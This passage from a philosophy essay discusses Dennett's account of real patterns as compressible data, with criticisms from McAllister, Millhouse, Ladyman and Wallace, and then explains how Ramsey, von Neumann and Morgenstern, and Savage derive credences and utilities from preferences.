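L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to recover the data once we have the model. Statisticians use this total to choose between models, and prefer the model that makes it smallest. Unlike the length of the shortest possible program, it is something they can calculate or estimate, provided they first settle on a code and a class of models.

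Gładziejewski illustrates the trade-off with the string 0110111001101110. A first model repeats 01 eight times. It takes 2 bits, if we ignore the instruction to repeat, but gets ten digits wrong. If each error costs 1 bit, the total is 12. A second model repeats 01101111 twice, which takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits and leaves no errors. The second model wins because a little extra length removes most of the mistakes. (An even better model, which he does not include, repeats 01101110 twice and fits perfectly with 8 bits.)

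Counting 1 bit for each error keeps the sums simple but leaves out the bits needed to say where the errors are. Picking out one position among 16 takes 4 bits, so the second model's two errors take 8 bits, and its total rises to 16, the same as copying out the string. As with the bar-code frames, whether there is any saving can depend on the code used for the errors.

Dennett describes three attitudes towards noise in a pattern. We may want an exact copy, and so record every exception. We may care only how much noise there is, in which case frames A and C show the same pattern, bar code with 25 per cent noise, although no two frames match dot for dot. Or we may ignore the noise or try to remove it, as a copy-editor does with spelling mistakes. We usually take the second or third attitude when we attribute beliefs to people in everyday life. For example, a friend might say that Anna generally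 takes an umbrella when she expects rain, without listing the mornings when she forgot.

### Jones and Brown bet on the next dot

A two-part description can be short because the model is simple or because it makes few errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers who choose differently between simplicity and accuracy when they bet on the colour of the next dot in a frame like E. Jones relies on the bars, which gives him an easy rule that is wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Both men allow for their errors when they accept odds.

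Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really pattern, and that the bars are only an appearance. Jones replies that if his pattern were an illusion he would be broke, and that he makes as much money as Brown with far less work. Suppose they bet £1 at a time at even odds. In a hundred bets, Jones wins 67 and makes a profit of £34, while Brown wins 95 and makes £90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, he makes £102 in the time Brown makes £90.

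Over 900 dots, Jones's errors take about 823 bits in the compact code and Brown's take about 258, so Brown has the shorter two-part description unless his rule takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Both patterns are still real on Dennett's criterion if both descriptions are shorter than the bit map. Which one is worth using depends on how quickly someone has to decide, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much calculation she can do.

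He thinks that evolution and culture have already made most of these choices for us, and that folk psychology is one result. Scientists make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering. He also gives the example of treating people in a market as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, which can be attractive even with a high error rate. The optimiser model is thus a pattern like Jones's. It may be real even if a psychologist can predict many of its failures, because her success would reveal more pattern without ruling out the simpler one. This defence fails if the optimiser model predicts a person's choices no better than guessing does.

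Dennett also accepts that two conflicting accounts of one person's beliefs could both describe real patterns. This is harder to accept than two rules describing the same dots, since people usually think there is a fact about what someone believes.

### A chess player made of squares

Dennett extends the argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off, and time passes in ticks. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off.

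Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the cells around them are off. The two end cells each have only one neighbour that is on, so they turn off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The row becomes a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. Another shape, the glider, has five cells and reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four ticks.

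Someone who knows about gliders can predict that one will be a hundred cells further along the diagonal after 400 ticks, without applying the rule to a single cell. The prediction has a small chance of failing, because the glider may run into something such as an "eater", a shape that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The language of gliders and eaters describes objects that move, change shape and disappear, even though no cell moves. People have used such objects to prove that the grid could contain a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. By one calculation, a version that also copied itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell.

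A computer built in Conway's Game of Life could play chess against itself. An observer who applied the rule cell by cell would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks to learn the next move. If she knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves, she can instead take the intentional stance, look for white's best move and predict the gliders that will appear. She may be wrong if the program plays badly or if stray debris breaks the machine. The rule determines what every cell does and everything is in view, so there is no hidden mind. Yet an observer who never thought of chess would miss a real pattern in the configuration.

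The example does not quite fit the definition of a pattern by compression. The rule and the starting position already form a short, exact description of everything that will happen on the grid. Attributing intentions to the chess player does not shorten that description, but it saves calculation and lets the observer make predictions without knowing the state of every cell. The same is true of people. In Dennett's example, we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him. This takes far less work and information than tracing every signal from his eyes to his muscles, as long as we only want to know whether he will duck.

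### One pattern, several possible causes

Dennett's program first drew perfect bars and then added noise to them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held roughly that folk psychology works in the same way, with an orderly process behind a person's messy behaviour and her beliefs written into that process. Dennett answers with a second set of frames that look much like the first but were produced in a different way.

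Dennett begins with blurry clusters of black dots, densest at five evenly spaced points along the frame and thinner in between. A program then repeatedly places a small window, three dots high, at random positions on the frame and changes all three dots to the majority colour. After many repetitions, most of the stray dots have gone and fairly sharp edges appear, although neither the clusters nor the window contained any instruction to draw a bar. Someone who looks closely can still find traces of the process, because edges sometimes fall at the ninth or eleventh dot instead of the tenth. He says it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and organise the data as bar code, even if we know which process produced a frame.

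He thinks the sharp distinctions between beliefs may have a similar origin. Brain activity may be continuous and complicated, and people may make it look precise by putting it into separate words. Selection can also produce order that nobody has written down. Birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that are stated nowhere in the bird, and a person may likewise reason sensibly without containing the rule she follows.

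This seems to leave beliefs with no causal role, a difficulty that constructivists also face about utilities. Dennett denies that beliefs lack one. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York with the same sign in Tokyo. The sign will draw a bigger crowd where more people understand it, and what it means to passers-by predicts the crowd's size better than its colour or lettering does. Since changing what people come to believe changes what they do, he concludes that the pattern is itself a causal power. This works if a cause is something whose variation makes a difference to the outcome. It will not satisfy a realist who wants to know which state inside a passer-by moved her legs, because the size of the crowd doesn't show that.

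### Every way of dividing the data

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that compression separates real patterns from bogus ones. Several critics and defenders of the idea contributed to *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026), edited by Tyler Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Don Ross. Millhouse explains in an interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (University of Arizona College of Information Science, 2026), that Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter but died before he could.

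In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) makes the most sweeping objection in the volume. He points out that we can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Scientists often make use of this freedom. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find one pattern in which the surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and explain it by the Earth's rotation. They find another in which the sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and explain it by variations in gravity. On a smaller scale, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end. Scientists can also use as data what others have treated as noise. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their records, until a researcher used them to work out how ozone levels had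 changed during the twentieth century.

McAllister argues that no objective test picks out the real patterns from all these possibilities. He says compression fails because it depends on the noise that happens to accompany a pattern. Suppose one pattern in an experiment has a genuine cause and another has none. We could change the surrounding causes so that the noise hides the first pattern and happens to favour the second. The second pattern would then compress the data better, although the first pattern's cause was still present. He thinks prediction fails too, because we can find any pattern in new data if we allow enough noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

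The argument about compression succeeds against anyone who thinks the shortest description must reveal the true cause, but Dennett does not claim this. His second set of frames is meant to show that one visible pattern may have different causes. His criterion also excludes more than McAllister allows. We could describe frame D as a portrait of a cat plus corrections, but about half the dots would need correcting, so the corrections would take about 900 bits and we would save nothing. If we chose an odd pattern because it happened to fit one frame, we could expect it to be wrong about half the time on the next. Jones and Brown have to do better than guessing, which is not an arbitrary standard.

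McAllister also argues that the world causes the whole of any data set and must therefore cause each part into which we divide it. But suppose someone's only deposit in a bank account is £100. We can write her balance as £137 minus £37, and it doesn't follow that anyone ever paid in £137. The deposit determines the total, but not how we choose to divide it. Similarly, we could divide Anna's behaviour into the actions of someone who loves getting wet and a very long list of lapses, even if nothing in her corresponds to such a love.

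### How much we read into the data

When we compress a picture, everyone agrees on the dots we start with. It is less clear what the equivalent data are for a person's behaviour. A film of Anna's morning records her movements, but somebody has to classify one of them as taking an umbrella before we can predict it from her beliefs.

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, questions Dennett's step from compressed data to scientific models. Dennett regards high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour because they are much simpler than low-level ones. Millhouse argues that data scientists' actual practice undermines this justification, and that defenders of real patterns need a revised programme of research. The film shows why the step is doubtful for beliefs. If it takes up eight billion bits, knowing that Anna expects rain might save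 a few thousand of them, because we can then predict that an umbrella will appear. It would not help us recover the angle of her elbow or the colour of the hall. That saving is enough to make the pattern real by Dennett's criterion, but it is a poor measure of how useful the attribution is for predicting the one thing we wanted to know.

Millhouse therefore proposed another criterion later that year, in *Really Real Patterns*. The criterion is how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, measured by the length of the program that would carry out the interpretation. The shorter the program, the better the claim that the system has the pattern. Someone who said that the clouds over a town were playing chess could list a move for each shape, but the list would have to be about as long as the game and would not help with tomorrow's clouds. For the chess player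 in the Game of Life, one fixed rule matches glider streams to moves throughout the game. In an article about the paper, the Santa Fe Institute gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's points of view. The researchers meant it as a warning to neuroscientists, who can read a pattern into their data when they interpret measurements, as they must, before they have a map of brain activity.

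Compression doesn't settle when we can justifiably describe a stockbroker's movements as ordering shares. The description is justified if the same fairly simple way of classifying movements works for other brokers on other days, but not if we need a new excuse for every movement. A short interpretation isn't enough on its own, because Dennett's lectern is very easy to interpret and its supposed desires predict nothing new.

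### Prediction and independent evidence

James Ladyman and Don Ross add conditions of this kind in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). As McAllister quotes their definition, a pattern must first be "projectible", meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. It must also have a model that gives us information with less "logical depth" than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a compact description to the data. Finally, no physically possible device should be able to make the same predictions using another real pattern of lower logical depth. Ladyman and Ross intend this last condition to exclude patterns we could do without.

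Measuring computation instead of length suits the chess player on the grid, because an observer who thinks about chess saves computation rather than bits. It also suits beliefs. A neuroscientist might one day predict everything about Anna that we now predict from her beliefs and desires. By this definition, that would count against the beliefs being real only if the neuroscientist's method took less computation, and tracing signals through a brain would take far more.

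McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross rely on physics to say which devices are possible, when they should be working out what the world contains without assuming any science. This is a fair complaint about a theory of everything that exists, but it matters less for beliefs, because Dennett asks only whether they are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and so takes physics for granted. McAllister also says that the last condition allows only one real pattern in each set of data. That seems too strong, because Jones's and Brown's patterns could both meet the condition. Brown's rule covers most of Jones's successes but takes more computation, so it doesn't disqualify the bars, and Jones's rule can't predict the errors that Brown has learned to expect.

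In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman goes further than Dennett and proposes that "to be is to be a real pattern". But he warns against taking the Game of Life as a guide to science, because its grid has one basic level and the cells are the only evidence for a glider. Scientists expect several independent kinds of evidence for a real object. They came to accept atoms when quite different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given quantity of matter. Scientific patterns also discard information. Physicists can describe a gas fairly well by its pressure, volume and temperature, though nobody could work out the position of each particle from these.

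His point about independent evidence sets a demanding test for beliefs and desires. If Anna buys an umbrella, tells a friend that it will rain and refuses a bet on a dry afternoon, three different kinds of behaviour support attributing the same belief to her. We would want more from the optimiser model, where the credence of 0.6 that we infer from her bets should also help to explain what she packs and says. If every kind of choice required a different number, we would have several local patterns and little reason to speak of her credence in rain. The evidence is never fully independent, because each inference relies on the assumption that she is rational. But we could be wrong to assume that she bets rationally and still be right to assume that she packs rationally.

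### What the word "real" adds

Physicists face a version of the same question about ordinary matter. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, imagines a sealed box a few centimetres across containing some water. A complete description of the water as atoms needs six numbers for each of about 10²⁴ particles, three for position and three for velocity. A description of it as a fluid treats it as continuous and only needs to specify how quantities such as density and temperature vary across the box. The theory of atoms does not mention fluids, but Wallace finds it absurd to conclude that there is no water in the box. He also rejects the idea that the fluid is just the sum of the atoms, since the atoms are separate points in empty space and the fluid has no gaps.

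He thinks real patterns offer a better answer. The fluid is a pattern in how the atoms behave, and we should count it as real because theories that refer to it explain and predict so much. He calls this principle "Dennett's Criterion", but it leaves him unsure what the word "real" adds. It can't mean that the pattern exists, because useless patterns exist too, or we could not call them useless. It also can't just mean that people find it useful to call the pattern real, because a scientist who used the theory of fluids without ever calling fluids real would do exactly the same work. If we define "real" by compression or predictive power, someone can still ask why that definition is the right one, and how two people who prefer different definitions could settle it.

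Wallace's own answer starts from the mathematics. Under suitable conditions, physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the equations for atoms, and this derivation does not depend on anyone's purposes. The equations do not determine whether we should describe the box as containing a substance with a density or parts that each have a mass, and that choice is partly a matter of convenience. Real patterns are only part of the answer, because the derivation explains why the convenient description works.

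For people, this difficulty is more serious than McAllister's. Nobody has derived folk psychology or the optimiser model from the behaviour of neurons, and Wallace says we have at most suggestive fragments of a reduction of thought to physics. He is cautious about extending his account to the mind, partly because scientists outside physics depend much more on ordinary language. Without a derivation, we can predict what Anna does by attributing beliefs and desires to her, but we don't know why this works or where it will fail. A physicist can work out when a gas will become too thin to treat as a fluid, but we have to watch a person's choices to find out when she will stop behaving like an expected utility maximiser.

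## Deriving utilities and probabilities from preferences

The umbrella example went from Anna's credence in rain and her utilities to her choice. The representation theorems go the other way, from a person's preferences to a probability function and a utility function that fit them. The functions fit if the person prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorems require the person's preferences to meet certain conditions, which decision theorists call axioms.

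### Ramsey's measurements

Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind in *Truth and Probability*, the 1926 essay in which he proposed to measure degrees of belief. He measured the strength of a person's belief by how far she would act on it, rather than by how strongly she feels about it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. The established method was to offer her bets for money, but Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey found this inexact. A second £100 may be worth less to her than the first, she may enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may change her opinion.

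The man under the tree also presents a problem, because his action shows what he believes only if we know what he wants. Ramsey solved this by finding one belief whose strength we can tell without knowing how much the person wants anything. He then used that belief to measure the person's desires, and those desires to measure the rest of the person's beliefs.

Suppose Anna could win two weeks in Venice, a weekend in Paris, a dinner out or nothing, and ranks them in that order from best to worst. We set the utility of Venice at 1 and of winning nothing at 0.

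1. We toss a coin whose result doesn't matter to her in itself. (Ramsey called propositions of this kind "ethically neutral".) We offer her either Venice on heads and nothing on tails, or nothing on heads and Venice on tails. If her credence in heads is p, these offers are worth p and 1 − p to her. If she is indifferent between them, p must be 0.5.
2. We look for a prize that she finds exactly as good as Venice on heads and nothing on tails. If it is the weekend in Paris, Paris has a utility of 0.5.
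3. We look for a prize that she finds exactly as good as Paris on heads and nothing on tails. If it is the dinner, the dinner has a utility of 0.25.
4. We offer her Venice if it rains this afternoon and nothing if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between this and the dinner for certain, her credence in rain is 0.25.

We can go on halving the gaps until the scale is as fine as we like. In general, if she is indifferent between Z for certain and an offer of X if P is true and Y if it is false, then

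Cr(P) = (U(Z) − U(Y)) / (U(X) − U(Y)).

The prizes must be worth the same to Anna whatever the weather, so a holiday next year is suitable but a picnic this afternoon isn't. Different prizes must also give the same credence. If her credence in rain is 0.25, an offer of Venice if it rains and Paris if it doesn't should be worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 to her. If she values it at 0.7 instead, the formula gives a credence of 0.4, and no single credence in rain explains both choices. Ramsey had to assume that this doesn't happen.

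Ramsey could also use the coin to define when one gap in value between outcomes is larger than another. If Anna would rather have Venice on heads and nothing on tails than Paris on heads and the dinner on tails, then for her the gap between Venice and Paris is larger than the gap between the dinner and nothing. Ramsey could therefore compare the strengths of her desires using only her preferences.

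The procedure assumes that Anna maximises expected utility. If she chose by some other rule, her indifference would not show that her credence was 0.25. Ramsey accepted this, and thought that the theory could not fit all the facts but was "a useful approximation to the truth". Bradley holds that nobody can measure anything without some theory of it, and that Ramsey's axioms give the conditions under which his measurements will work. The method also assumes that a person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. If Anna's credences in rain and in no rain added up to 0.9, Ramsey's method could not reveal it.

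The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that some of the offers are absurd. Ramsey's method requires us to know, for example, how a person ranks an offer of sunshine if one party wins the election and snow if it loses. To get her to choose, we would have to persuade her that we control the weather, which would change the beliefs we wanted to measure. Bradley avoids this problem by asking her which possibility she would prefer to be true, but this measures judgements that she makes by reflecting and then reports. A method based only on observed choices would, as Bradley says, work on earthworms as well as on people.

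### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the task easier in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by taking the probabilities as given. The person ranks lotteries that offer prizes with stated chances. Briggs (2014), in *Day 2*, a set of lecture notes, lists their axioms, of which these do most of the work:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
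- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A or C to one that gives B or C with the same chances.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some chance of getting A rather than C that she finds exactly as good as B for certain.
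- **Reduction.** She cares only about her overall chance of each prize, and not about how many draws it takes to settle it.

If Anna broke transitivity by preferring Venice to Paris, Paris to the dinner and the dinner to Venice, no utility function could fit her preferences, because the utility of Venice would have to be higher than itself. The independence axiom is easier to doubt. It requires that if Anna prefers Paris to the dinner, she also prefers a coin flip that gives her Paris on heads and a book on tails to one that gives her the dinner on heads and the same book on tails. The rationale is that she gets the book on tails either way, so it shouldn't affect her choice between Paris and the dinner on heads. Without this axiom, the value of a prize could depend on what else she might have won, and we could not calculate the value of a lottery by averaging the values of its prizes. Experimenters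 have found that people regularly violate both transitivity and independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern prove that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function fits them under which the utility of every lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. In the proof, the utility of a prize is defined using a lottery that gives Anna either Venice or nothing. It is the chance of Venice at which she finds the lottery exactly as good as the prize. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and there is only one because she always prefers a higher chance of Venice to a lower one.

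Suppose a concert is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of Venice, and a scarf is as good as a 0.2 chance. A lottery gives her the concert on heads and the scarf on tails. Independence lets us replace each prize with its equivalent chance of Venice, and reduction then gives her an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.4, the average of the two prizes' utilities.

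The axioms fix the utility function except for its zero point and its unit. Any other function U′ that does the same job has the form

U′ = aU + b, where a is greater than 0.

If a is 20 and b is 10, the utilities of nothing, the dinner, Paris and Venice change from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to 10, 15, 20 and 30. Paris is still halfway between nothing and Venice, but its utility is no longer twice that of the dinner, so it is meaningless to say that Anna wants Paris twice as much as the dinner. If Venice has a higher number on Anna's scale than on her neighbour's, we also cannot conclude that she wants it more, because we chose each person's zero and unit separately.

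### Savage

Nobody tells Anna the chance of rain when she leaves home. For such cases, Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. The person ranks acts, and Savage represents each act as a list of outcomes, one for each state of the world. He treats a preference as a disposition to choose.

Savage also assumes completeness and transitivity, but replaces independence with the "sure-thing principle", under which a preference between two acts depends only on the states where their outcomes differ. Suppose Anna has two offers that both give her a book if it doesn't rain. If it rains, the first gives her Paris and the second gives her the dinner. If she prefers the first offer, she must still prefer it when we replace the book in both offers with Venice, or with nothing.

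He then uses her preferences to define which of two events she thinks is more probable. If she would rather win a prize in the event of rain than win the same prize in the event of snow, she thinks rain is more probable than snow. His remaining axioms ensure that exactly one probability function fits all these comparisons. He can then treat acts as lotteries with these probabilities and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive the utilities.

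| | What the person ranks | What the theorist supplies | What the theorist derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | offers of the form "X if P, Y if not" | propositions that don't matter to her in themselves | utilities first, then credences |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | lotteries | the chance of each prize | utilities |
| Savage | acts, as lists of outcomes in each state | outcomes worth the same in every state | probabilities first, then utilities |

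Savage's probability function is unique, and his utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. But as Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out, the functions are unique only once we have decided to describe the person as maximising expected utility and to represent her credences by a probability function. (The philosopher Lyle Zynda has described the same preferences in a different way.)

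Savage's result depends on assuming that any outcome can occur in any state and is worth the same in all of them. Bradley objects that hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot afternoon. We could describe the outcome as "hot chocolate on a cold evening", but Savage's framework would then require the person to rank an act that gives her hot chocolate on a cold evening even when the evening is hot. Ramsey needs only a few propositions, such as how a coin lands, to have no effect on the value of anything else. But Bradley thinks Savage's axioms make better rules of rationality. Someone who has never heard of expected utility can find the sure-thing principle sensible, but has little reason to accept Ramsey's axioms except that they make his measurements possible.

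### The case for taking the functions as a description

According to Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the standard interpretation of these results is constructivist.

This view has a good answer to what makes Anna's credence in rain 0.25 rather than 0.26, a question that troubles realists. She can't tell the difference by looking inward. But if her preferences satisfy the axioms, there is some offer she would accept if her credence were 0.26 and refuse if it were 0.25. The exact number summarises a very large set of preferences, so no single feeling or thought has to be that precise.

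The summary can also be very short. Suppose the afternoon may be dry, showery or very wet, and that an act assigns one of Anna's four prizes to each kind of weather. There are 4³ = 64 such acts, which gives her 2,016 pairs to compare. If her preferences fit the theory, four numbers determine all 2,016 comparisons. They are the utilities of Paris and the dinner, and two of the probabilities, which fix the third because all three sum to 1. So few comparisons would leave some room to vary the numbers, which is why Ramsey assumes that there is always a further outcome midway between any two. By Dennett's criterion, whatever is in Anna's brain, her preferences contain a real pattern because we can describe them so briefly.

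Constructivists can also explain why credences and utilities are connected to choice. On their view, having a credence of 0.25 consists in having preferences that fit it, so the connection needs no further explanation. Realists treat it as a further fact about Anna that her inner quantities produce choices in line with the formula. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey himself replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one that treats it as a condition of consistency.

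### From fitting a description to having a mind like that

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can't establish what credences and utilities are. The theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't follow that she does maximise it. Similarly, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

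They imagine a case in which a person's credences and utilities differ from the functions the theorem derives from his preferences. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem gives the same functions as before, which no longer match his credences and utilities.

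A constructivist may say that this story is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem doesn't show this, so she needs a further premise to connect the functions to people's minds. They argue that this premise must be either an unjustified empirical claim or an uninteresting definition.

Meacham and Weisberg consider three empirical versions. On the "actual" view, people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the resulting functions describe their credences and utilities. They object that beliefs and desires are entangled with much else besides preference. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. People also seem to violate the axioms in ordinary life. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Both trips save $10, so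 it is hard to see how only one could be worth the drive.

We could save the theory by supposing that the shopper enjoys a big percentage discount, since she gets 20 per cent off the groceries and less than half a per cent off the computer. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if we count every impulse, habit and bias as part of what a person wants, utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". No one could then fail to maximise it. We would have to say that a dieter who eats a cake did exactly what he most wanted, whereas we ordinarily say that he gave in to temptation and acted against his own interests.

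The "approximate" view is only that people nearly satisfy the axioms and that the functions roughly describe them. Meacham and Weisberg say that this is trivial if we allow a loose enough fit. To make it interesting, they require that no other theory at the same level of abstraction fits better, and they think several theories do. They add that the view gives up the precision that made the theorems attractive, since we already knew without them that people tend to stake more on what they believe more strongly.

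Their requirement is too strict for someone who claims only to have found a real pattern. Jones's rule about the bars described a real pattern even though Brown's rule made fewer mistakes. But they are right that a rough fit can't define what a credence is, because many slightly different functions will fit about equally well.

The last empirical version is the "counterfactual" view, called the "modal" view in *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier draft of Meacham and Weisberg's paper. On this view, if a person's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the resulting functions would describe her credences and utilities. Experiments on real people can neither refute nor support this. A person might come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, including by following some rule other than maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg compare the view to the claim that if people were perfect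 utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Such people might instead have bodily desires and a very strong will. Even if the counterfactual view were true, we couldn't use it to work out what credences Anna has now, when her preferences break the axioms.

If the premise is a definition, we decide to use "credence" and "utility" for whatever the theorem gives us. Anyone who breaks the axioms then has no credences or utilities, and anyone who satisfies them maximises expected utility automatically. The definition might still be useful if it could replace the everyday ideas, as a chemist's definition of salt can replace a cook's. Meacham and Weisberg agree that it is simple and precise, but think that it applies to too few people and that, unlike the everyday ideas, it can't be used to explain what an ordinary person did or to tell her that she chose badly.

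The same gap matters when people use the theorems to give advice. Suppose a man's own credences and desires give drinking a glass of whisky the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because they may be exactly those of a puritan who maximises expected utility. If the axioms are the only rules of rationality, he has done nothing irrational.

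David Christensen tries to fill this gap by proposing that if a person is more confident of B than of A, she ought to prefer winning a prize if B happens to winning it if A happens. This norm would forbid many mismatches between belief and preference. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that the norm depends only on the order of her credences. If we squared every credence in a probability function, the order would stay the same, so a person with the squared credences would still obey the norm. But credences of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in no rain would become about 0.06 and 0.56, which don't add up to 1.

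Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make the point differently in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), with the case of a person who has credences but no preferences. If such a person is possible, credences can't be a way of describing preferences. She might look at a black sky and be fairly sure that it was going to rain. But Ramsey's method could not measure her credence, because she would find Venice no better than nothing, so the top and bottom of his formula would both be zero.

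### Constructivist replies

A constructivist can ask what would show that Holmes now has Moriarty's credences and desires. If he is pleased to hear that Adler is in danger, and astonished when she turns up unharmed, that is some evidence of a change. But this evidence consists of other things he says, feels and does. The constructivist could therefore still hold that the functions describe a pattern, but one that includes more than his ranking of plans. If nothing in his speech, feelings or behaviour had changed, it would be much less clear what it meant to say that he had Moriarty's credences and desires.

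"Preference functionalism" is Elliott's name for the view that we can characterise credences largely, if not entirely, in terms of preferences. On one version, the correct credences and utilities are those that make the best overall sense of how a person is disposed to behave. On another, a credence is a state that typically gives rise to certain preferences. The word "typically" allows for the Holmes case, because an injury could stop a state from having its usual effects. It could also allow for Eriksson and Hájek's example, if the person who wants nothing has a state that would guide her choices as soon as she wanted something. But anyone who says this accepts that she is now in a state that is not itself a preference, and so gives up the view that the functions only describe preferences.

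A better answer to the charge that utility is only a residue is that, although we can always find some utility that fits a single choice, we have to keep it for the next one. If we say that a shopper values a 20 per cent discount enough to cross town for it, we should expect her to cross town to pay $4 instead of $5 for a sandwich. If she does, we have learned something about her. If she doesn't, and we have to invent a new pleasure for each purchase, our description of her will be as long as a list of what she bought. So a utility function has content as long as we decide in advance what counts as the same outcome. Constructivists then have to accept that their account might fit people badly.

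Utility and probability functions are harder to derive for people who break the axioms. One option is to find functions that fit most of a person's preferences and treat the rest as mistakes, as Buchak did with the person who once left her umbrella at home. Easwaran doubts that we can always divide preferences in this way. Even if some of them were enough to determine the functions, he sees no obvious reason to treat the others as the mistakes rather than the reverse. For example, if Anna crosses town for cheap groceries but not for a cheap computer, either choice could be the mistake.

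Savage's theorem also leaves out many credences that people seem to have. As Elliott explains, Savage assigns probabilities only to sets of states, such as the weather, and not to a person's own acts or their outcomes. Anna may be fairly confident that she will take her umbrella and arrive dry, but Savage's function covers neither belief. Some decision theorists reply that nobody can have a credence about an act while deciding whether to do it. Elliott finds this implausible. If he is right, the function describes only part of what Anna believes, and the constructivist needs another account of the rest.

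### Starting from credences and values

Easwaran does decision theory in the opposite order, taking a person's credences and the values she puts on outcomes as given and working out what she ought to prefer. He starts with dominance, the rule that she should prefer an act if its outcome is better in every state. He then adds that she should be indifferent to which of two equally probable states brings her a given prize, and to a trade-off that makes an act worse in one state and better by the same amount in another, equally probable one.

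We can apply these rules to Anna's original choice, where her credence in rain was 0.6 and the outcomes were worth 0, 5 and 10. We divide the possibilities into five equally probable states, three with rain and two without. Each row below the first differs from the row above it by one trade-off, so she should be indifferent between the two.

| | Rain 1 | Rain 2 | Rain 3 | Dry 1 | Dry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
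| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Move 4 from Dry 1 to Rain 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Move 2 from Dry 1 to Rain 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Move 2 from Dry 2 to Rain 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Move 4 from Dry 2 to Rain 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is therefore as good as an act worth 4 in every state. Taking it is worth 5 in every state, so by dominance she should take it. The formula gives the same answer, but this argument doesn't assume that she should maximise an average. Easwaran proves that, when probabilities and utilities are numerical and expected utilities are finite, his rules give every preference that expected utility theory gives.

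They also settle some cases that the formula can't. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. The expected utility is infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the total. A second game that always pays one unit more also has infinite expected utility, so the formula can't rank them, but the second game is better by dominance.

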